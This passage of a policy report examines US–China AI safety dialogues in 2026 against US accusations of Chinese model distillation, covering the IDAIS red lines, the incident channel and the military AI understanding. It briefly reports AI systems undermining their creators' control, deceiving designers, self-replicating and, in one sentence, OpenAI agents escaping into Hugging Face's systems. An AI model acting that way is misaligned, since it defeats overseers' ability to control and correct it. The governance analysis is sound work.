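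General support from leaders helps but is not enough. Bush administration officials favoured restarting the laboratory exchange, and Barack Obama endorsed it as a presidential candidate in 2008, but neither administration would put Qian's two conditions in writing. Leaders who back AI talks may also have to defend them publicly as useful to their own country.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

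In the nuclear cases, governments owned the technology. Once the State Department approved the Chinese exchange, the Energy Department could instruct its laboratories to take part and tell them what to discuss. In frontier AI, private companies hold most of the know-how. Two presidents can agree to compare safety tests, but they still need companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot to explain how their tests work, and those companies have customers and trade secrets to protect.

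The nuclear laboratories defended their exchange against politicians who accused China of spying, as did Hecker and Di Capua. In AI, however, Anthropic and OpenAI made the accusations before the government did. The people best able to explain why a technical exchange is safe therefore also say that Chinese companies have been stealing from them.

Private ownership helps dialogue because a company can invite Chinese safety researchers to its offices, as OpenAI did in October, without waiting for six agencies to agree. But its engineers lack the shared rules that protected nuclear scientists, who knew which facts their government had classified. An engineer who describes a way of testing AI models for deception may give away something the company considers valuable without breaking any law.

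Hecker thinks China's scientists were more interested in learning from Los Alamos how Americans organised research than in getting particular weapon designs, because design details soon go out of date while good methods last. A model's weights also lose value within months, as better models appear. The methods that a safety exchange would share, such as ways of testing a model and judging the results, could remain useful to a rival for much longer.

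## Unofficial dialogues and joint statements on red lines

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI unofficially for more than six years when Anthropic complained of Chinese distillation in February 2026. Unlike the single government meeting in Geneva, these dialogues happened often enough to allow a comparison before and after the accusations, and little changed in public. The clearest sign of harm dates from 2025, before the distillation dispute, when two Chinese organisations that the US had just blacklisted were missing from a joint statement.

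### The main channels

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has the longest record. Its members are specialists in AI and national security, including former officials such as Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, and the teams have stayed fairly constant. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025), and 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. That is about two rounds a year both in the 63 months to January 2025 and in the 17 months after, so the pace held through Trump's return to office and the lapse of official talks. But only the last four of those 17 months came after Anthropic's complaint.

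In August 2024 the two teams published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, told China Daily that the point was partly to understand "why we define things differently". Members have since written together about terrorists and criminals who might misuse AI. Hass said on a Brookings podcast that progress had been "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. One unproductive round after an accusation would therefore be weak evidence that the accusation had harmed the dialogue.

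The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve more scientists and fewer security experts. Four computer scientists started them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. There have been five, held near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Each produced a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. People from Canada, Britain and Singapore also sign, so IDAIS is not strictly a US–China channel.

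Less is public about the Carnegie Endowment's dialogues. Scott Singer, who co-directs its work on Chinese AI, convenes Track II talks, according to a biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In July 2025, Carnegie, Tsinghua, Oxford researchers and Concordia AI hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. People from industry, universities and think tanks on several continents attended, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Fourteen months later, the two governments were exploring an alert system for AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The workshop may have contributed to the idea, but nobody has shown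 a link.

Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, also held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If contact with Americans became too difficult, some of the discussion could move to these meetings, though the Europeans couldn't speak for the companies that build most frontier models.

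### The red lines, from Beijing to London

At the first IDAIS meeting, the scientists asked for red lines but did not list them. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Wasil and Durgin record. They drew up the list at the second meeting, in March 2024, and published it in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five entries:

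- **Replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved this and helped. This includes building a different system of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
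- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The other red lines depend on the fifth, because a model that can hide its abilities will pass any test for them. The list is still too vague to enforce. The scientists gave no numbers, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as "unduly" or "substantially". They also mixed limits on what a system does, such as the line on power seeking, with limits on what it is able to do, such as the line on cyberattacks. A model could cross the cyberattack line without attacking anyone.

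Their enforcement plan was more specific. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. That last measure would be hard to separate from trade policy today because Washington is already considering sanctions over distillation.

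In Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed how developers could prove compliance. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model is close to a red line and needs stricter testing. Above a threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that convinces other scientists the system is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asked states to treat safety as a field for cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Chinese and Western scientists agreed on this compartmentalisation 17 months before Anthropic's complaint.

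The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had described the danger as mostly in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for safety assurances from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify. Behaviour is easier to check than ability in one respect, because inspectors can look for it in a system's records without running sensitive tests of what the model could do, but this reveals a violation only after it has happened.

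Suspicion of spying matters most in verification. A participant in several unofficial dialogues wrote in Geopolitechs that Chinese experts were likely to reject any inspection of a model's weights, training data or code, but that promises would be hard to check without such access. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting urges Chinese and American scientists to work out independent checks that reveal neither model weights nor trade secrets. American companies would want the same protection.

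In September 2025 a much larger group signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The more than 200 signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and current or former staff of Baidu, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The call left the details to governments, which made it easier to sign. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

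Broader groups find it harder to agree on the content of red lines. A 2025 workshop in Athens discussed seven areas for red lines, adding subjects such as children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights to the dangers on the Beijing list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that not everyone supported the specific proposals.

The fifth IDAIS meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. The scientists predicted that within a year, terrorists and criminals with very limited resources would have some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in both languages. It names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate,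 and its recommendations are the most practical so far:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and put them in a legal agreement.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, and check the identity of users of the most dangerous ones.
- Governments should require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.
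- Developers of open-weight models should study how to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training data.

| Meeting | Main demand | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines | Timed to precede Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, with registration of powerful models | Senior Chinese officials met the scientists |
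| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds and safety cases | Policymakers joined, with a former Irish president |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable limits on AI behaviour | Senior Chinese officials met the scientists |
| London, April 2026 | Binding tests before release, aimed at misuse | None described in Tsinghua's accounts |

### Before and after the accusations

Chinese officials gave the statements more visible support than American officials did. In Beijing they "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took their presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. Ya-Qin Zhang later said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when writing policy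 (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). Zhang gave no example, and he is not a neutral judge because he helped found IDAIS.

In Shanghai, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Both meetings at which senior Chinese officials received the scientists took place in China. Nothing comparable happened in Venice, long before the accusations, so the lack of a similar meeting in London doesn't show that Beijing had cooled towards the dialogues. None of the first four lists of signatories includes a serving American official.

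The London meeting came two months after Anthropic's complaint and four days before the White House memo, so it can show only the effect of the first round of accusations. The scientists did not mention distillation or stolen weights. They shifted their focus from loss of control to misuse, but this is more likely because new models could find and exploit software flaws than because of the theft dispute. Tsinghua's publicity is better evidence of the memo's effect, because the university published the full statement on 27 May, after the memo, and promoted it again a week later. If the memo had made joint work with Americans embarrassing in Beijing, a leading state university would probably have publicised the statement less.

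Some of the London proposals relate to the theft dispute. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to use a dangerous model, and also for a Chinese developer to distil it through false accounts. Delaying the release of open-weight models would particularly affect Chinese companies, since they release the weights of most of their models. Chinese scientists accepted both measures in a statement about terrorists and criminals. They might have been much less willing to sign if it had presented the measures as protection against China.

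Joint work also continued after the later accusations. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), released in July 2026, the month of the charge against Moonshot, had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and CAICT, a Chinese government research academy. It covers how to test AI systems, build them securely and assess the risk of losing control. Such documents usually take months to draft, so most of the work may have preceded the charge. The joint proposal for nuclear-style safeguards in September and Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October both followed the three agencies' advisory, so they are better evidence that contact continued after it.

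### Who signed, who travelled and who wrote papers together

In Shanghai, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the same statement as Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. Fourteen months later, the US agencies named StepFun as one of the six companies distilling American models. Another of the six was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines.

Nobody from the other four accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, signed any of the first four statements, and neither did anyone from OpenAI or Google. Most of these companies were absent when relations were better, so their absence from a future meeting would not by itself show that the accusations kept them away.

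Two other absences look more like damage. Leaders of Zhipu and of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed both statements in 2024. Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 and the academy in March, and neither organisation appears among the Shanghai signatories that July. The list restricts exports and does not bar anyone from conferences, but it gives Western hosts reason to be careful and the listed organisations reason to be resentful. The pattern fits the view that penalties do more harm than accusations. However, ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing and nobody from the company signed again, even though it was not on the list. Invitations and topics also change between meetings, so two cases are only suggestive.

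None of the organisers' published accounts mentions a dialogue cancelled or a visa refused because of the theft accusations. Some meetings take place in third countries, but this is a long-standing practice. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting in neutral countries for years when Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) described the practice, and they met online during the pandemic. Xiao Qian has suggested that experts meet in third countries, which her own dialogue already does. IDAIS has met twice in China, three times in Europe and never in the United States.

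Travel to China also continued. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month after Anthropic's complaint, according to Tsinghua IIIS. Travel from China to the United States is more of a concern, because Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid the country, according to a 2025 report. That advice applied more to people who know company secrets than to academics.

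The strongest evidence that unofficial talks can outlast a breakdown between governments comes from the two years in which the governments held no talks on AI. The participant wrote in Geopolitechs that exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies stayed "relatively active", and that Americans brought practical suggestions, such as shared methods for limiting what AI agents are allowed to do. MacCarthy and Schonander also report that informal conversations continued. But most of this period came before the distillation dispute, so it is weaker evidence on whether unofficial talks can outlast accusations against the companies whose staff take part.

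Co-authorship is one measure of ordinary scientific contact outside conferences. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than those of any other two countries. China has been the Americans' main foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. China could also keep that rank while its share declined. If, hypothetically, its share of American safety papers fell from 12 to 8 per cent while Britain's stayed at 6, China would still come first.

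Even an up-to-date count of joint publications would be slow to show any effect of the accusations, because scientists who publish together in 2026 may have started the work a year or two earlier. The number of new joint projects would be a better early measure, but nobody reports it systematically.

### What confidentiality and self-selection hide

The Chatham House rule helps people speak frankly, but it also hides the damage that accusations are most likely to do. After an accusation, a company engineer might still attend a meeting but say only what is already on the company's website. The organisers would record the meeting as a success, and the other participants would notice the difference but could not say publicly who had held back. The organisers also depend on funders and the goodwill of two governments, so they have little reason to announce that a session went badly or that a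 ministry refused someone permission to travel.

Self-selection adds to the problem. Yao, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four of the first IDAIS statements. They were committed to cooperation from the start, so they are less likely than most to leave over a quarrel about distillation. Suppose 30 people normally attend a dialogue and ten of them quietly decline after an accusation. If the organisers find ten replacements, the published list still has 30 names, but professors may have replaced the meeting's only engineers from frontier companies.

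The same secrecy makes it harder to show that the accusations did harm. An expert who says that meetings have become harder to arrange may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause is visas, money, export controls or fear of spying. People who decline an invitation rarely explain why, and saying they are "too busy" is safer than giving a political reason. Organisers could help show the causes without naming anyone by publishing how many people they invited from each country and from companies, how many accepted, and how many failed to get a visa or their employer's permission.

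## The government talks of 2026, set beside the accusations

Official talks leave a clearer record than unofficial dialogues because governments announce their meetings and usually publish what they agreed. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each meeting went ahead even though the US had made a new accusation or tightened a restriction in the previous few weeks. The meetings produced a government dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an understanding about AI in military decisions. There is much less evidence that anyone has used them.

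### Accusations and meetings in order

| Accusation, threat or restriction | Next diplomatic step | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April: White House memo on distillation | Mid-May: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI | About three weeks |
| 22 July: US officials accuse Moonshot, and Bessent then threatens sanctions | 20 September: first AI exchange, in New York | 60 days |
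| 8 September: three US agencies name six Chinese companies | 20 September: the New York exchange; 25 September: the Washington summit ends with the AI Dialogue and the incident channel | 12 and 17 days |
| 29 October: spying allegations around Nvidia | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 21 days |
| 16 November: new US limits on China's access to advanced chips | 19 November: the Shenzhen meeting | 3 days |
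| 20 November: House committee report on distillation | Mid-December: Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | About three weeks |

The short intervals mean little by themselves, because the leaders had planned most of these meetings well in advance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had announced in May that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Cancelling a state visit over distillation would have been drastic for either side.

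The New York exchange is a better test, because the two governments could have dropped it quietly. Reuters reported on 21 July that they were planning AI talks for September. Its five sources said that Bessent would lead the American side but that the dates, participants and agenda were still open, according to Quartz (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) adds that the talks were to cover the risks of frontier models and tensions over the race to build them. US officials accused Moonshot the day after the Reuters report, and the agencies issued their advisory twelve days before the talks, but the two sides still met when they had planned to.

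Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China, having just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. The same commentators expected more American controls on Chinese AI. If Beijing shared these views, a new accusation gave it no reason to avoid the talks.

### What the two governments announced

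In May, the United States and China agreed only to hold talks on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, topic or list of participants. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists commenting on the visit considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

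Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. They met to discuss trade, and Xinhua's account in China Daily mentioned AI only in its last sentence. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported Bessent's description of the meeting as "very successful". Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, according to Roytburg. Both governments seem to have counted it as the first round, because their texts published after the Washington summit refer to the "next" exchange.

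Those texts differ slightly. In the American text, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue, and the next exchange "will occur in November 2026". Only the American wording allows an earlier exchange. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

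The leaders differed more in what they said the talks were for. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Roytburg reported. According to the Chinese account of their talks, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*).

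Chinese and American officials continued to disagree after the summit. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who had signed the April memo on distillation, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting to global rules for AI, which Washington would presumably oppose even if no Chinese company had distilled an American model.

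*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make good relations depend less on the two presidents. Separately from the AI channel, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

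### The incident channel

At the New York talks, the US proposed a channel through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed the proposal there. Five days later, both governments announced that they would set up the channel, but neither announcement defined what counted as an incident.

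*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But those two governments agreed on what they feared, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI incident could take many forms, such as a stolen password, a model that gives dangerous advice or a program that copies itself onto other computers.

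For a warning to reach Beijing, an American company would first have to notice the problem and tell the US government. Officials would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, how much to reveal and whom to contact. Someone in China would have to receive the message, understand it and have the authority to act. A warning from China would have to go through the same steps.

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state broadcaster's social media account, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. Its main example was a model that escapes human control. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

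The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July closely resembles Yuyuan Tantian's example and shows why the definition matters. Under the American proposal, officials would first have to decide whether the escape threatened national security or was a matter for the two companies and the police. Beijing might expect a warning that Washington saw no reason to send.

Two months after the summit, there was little sign that the channel was operating. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) described it as a channel the Americans still hoped to build with China. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

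Accusations of theft could make the channel less useful even if both governments set it up. A good warning about a dangerous model has to describe what the model can do and how it got past its safeguards. American officials who expect China to copy American models may leave out those details. Chinese officials may hesitate to report a problem with a Chinese model if they expect the Americans to ask first whether its developer distilled it from Claude.

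Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, the sort of problem the channel could handle. He cited the attacks to argue that American companies needed to stay ahead. It is not publicly known whether Washington also sent Beijing a private warning with the technical details.

### Human control of military decisions

Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed that people need to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

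Two years later, Bessent described a broader agreement. On his return from Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people "should always be involved" when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

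| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations; possibly all military decisions made by AI |
| Role of people | Control the decision | Be "involved" in it |
| Public source | Accounts by both governments | Bessent's interview |
| Way to check compliance | None | None announced |

The new agreement covers far more weapons, but in vaguer terms. Bessent worded its rule in two ways in the same interview. One wording requires people to take part in every military decision AI makes, while the other is about launching major operations. A ship's defensive gun can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to approve the shot, which would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second.

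"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a computer is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

Chinese reports of the Shenzhen meeting gave Xi's position in more general terms. The headline in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, was that China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it states what Xi wanted the two countries to do and does not mention weapons. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stressed the contrast between the two leaders at the same summit. The 2024 statement covers less but is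 the firmer commitment, because both governments published it in nearly the same terms.

Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right that rivalry didn't hinder it, since neither government seems to want a computer to start a war. That shared interest also makes the agreement weak evidence that dialogue can withstand accusations of theft, as does the fact that neither side had to show the other a model, share a test or trust the other's companies.

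### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the round of the AI Dialogue due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. Phoenix TV took this to mean that the Americans would hold consultations on AI during the summit. But in reports of his 20 November interview, Bessent described only what the two presidents had agreed.

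In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as "set for November" and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or published its results.

The two governments may have treated the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed. Xinhua reported the New York exchange within a day in September, so several weeks without a report make a full meeting of delegations less likely. If the round was delayed, the theft accusations are only one possible reason. The leaders had a trade dispute to discuss, and in Shenzhen they also held the first three-way summit with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen*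 (2026).

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club near Miami. The known agenda is mainly trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what happens to the tariff truce, which they extended in September by only two months.

The G20 itself is unlikely to do much about AI. Stan reported that Washington has asked G20 members not to govern the technology. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the US had stripped down the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Any progress on the AI Dialogue in Miami would therefore have to come from the two leaders or the officials who travel with them.

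### Whether anyone raised theft in the talks

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at least once, in Chengdu in July. Their warning was narrower than the public accusations. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

The exchange stayed out of the news until November. Chinese officials were more accommodating in it than their commerce ministry was in public at the end of the same month, when it threatened countermeasures. This is some evidence that China can discuss the subject calmly in private. But the discussion seems to have achieved little, because the US agencies publicly accused six companies two months later. Washington may have gone public partly because the Chengdu exchange had produced no commitments, though no official has said so.

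It is not known whether theft came up in September. Asia Times had expected intellectual property and the risks of frontier AI to be near the top of the summit's agenda. Neither the eight items China published nor the paragraph on AI in the American text mentions intellectual property or distillation. The negotiators may have left the subject out to protect the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended for other disputes. Or they may have argued about it and agreed on nothing worth publishing.

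Bessent said the Nvidia spying allegations did not come up between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. In the reported parts of the interview, he did not say whether they discussed distillation. So American officials are known to have confronted Chinese officials about AI theft only once in 2026, at a meeting of regulators outside the AI Dialogue.

### Testing the forecast

Paul Triolo had warned that Chinese retaliation for American penalties could derail the AI exchange and the September summit. Both took place, but the reports of the September and November meetings mention no sanctions on any company for distillation, so his warning remains largely untested. The events of 2026 do show that talks could start while Washington was accusing and threatening Chinese companies.

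The participants were also more senior in 2026. A department head from the foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, while in 2026 a vice premier met the Treasury Secretary and the presidents discussed AI themselves. But the officials Xinhua named in New York all deal with trade. Senior officials gave the talks authority, but they also had to divide their time between AI, tariffs and rare earths.

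The agenda was narrow, covering an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a way to report incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models. Others wanted much more. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two countries first to agree on which risks count as major and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and to bring more countries in. Roytburg reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check one another's compliance.

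The talks were weakest on implementation. By early December, the two sides had held one confirmed exchange on AI, as part of a trade meeting. They had agreed to set up a channel but had not published rules for using it, and they had an understanding on military AI that one government had described in an interview. Ten weeks is a short time for two large bureaucracies, so slow progress alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

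### Why survival does not rule out harm

Both leaders had strong reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI. In September China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and Washington wanted Chinese shipments of rare earths to return to normal. Each president also wanted the other to attend a summit he was about to host. Even if the accusations had cut the chance of the September meeting from, say, 95 to 80 per cent, it would most likely still have taken place, and observers would not have seen the damage.

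Continued talks don't show that the accusations are harmless, because the talks have also continued despite US export controls. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Washington instead tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump, but few people would conclude from this that the controls don't affect what China is willing to offer.

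Washington may also have held back penalties to protect the talks. Bessent had threatened in July to put companies on a trade blacklist for distillation, but the September advisory only recommended defences. When the US expanded its export blacklist in November, as part of the dispute over chips, it added Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia, one of them linked to Alibaba, Caixin reported. If the prospect of a summit kept Moonshot and DeepSeek off the list, the damage that Triolo feared could still come once the leaders have less to gain from each other. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts already see the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the détente.

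The accusations may also have narrowed the agenda. The two governments chose subjects, such as reporting incidents and comparing general practices, that reveal little about how a model works. They announced no joint testing of models, the kind of cooperation most exposed to distillation. Fear of theft could explain these choices, but so could Trump's dislike of new rules, the shortage of time in September and ordinary commercial secrecy. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended modest talks for other reasons. Only the negotiators know whether anyone proposed joint testing and then dropped it because of distillation.
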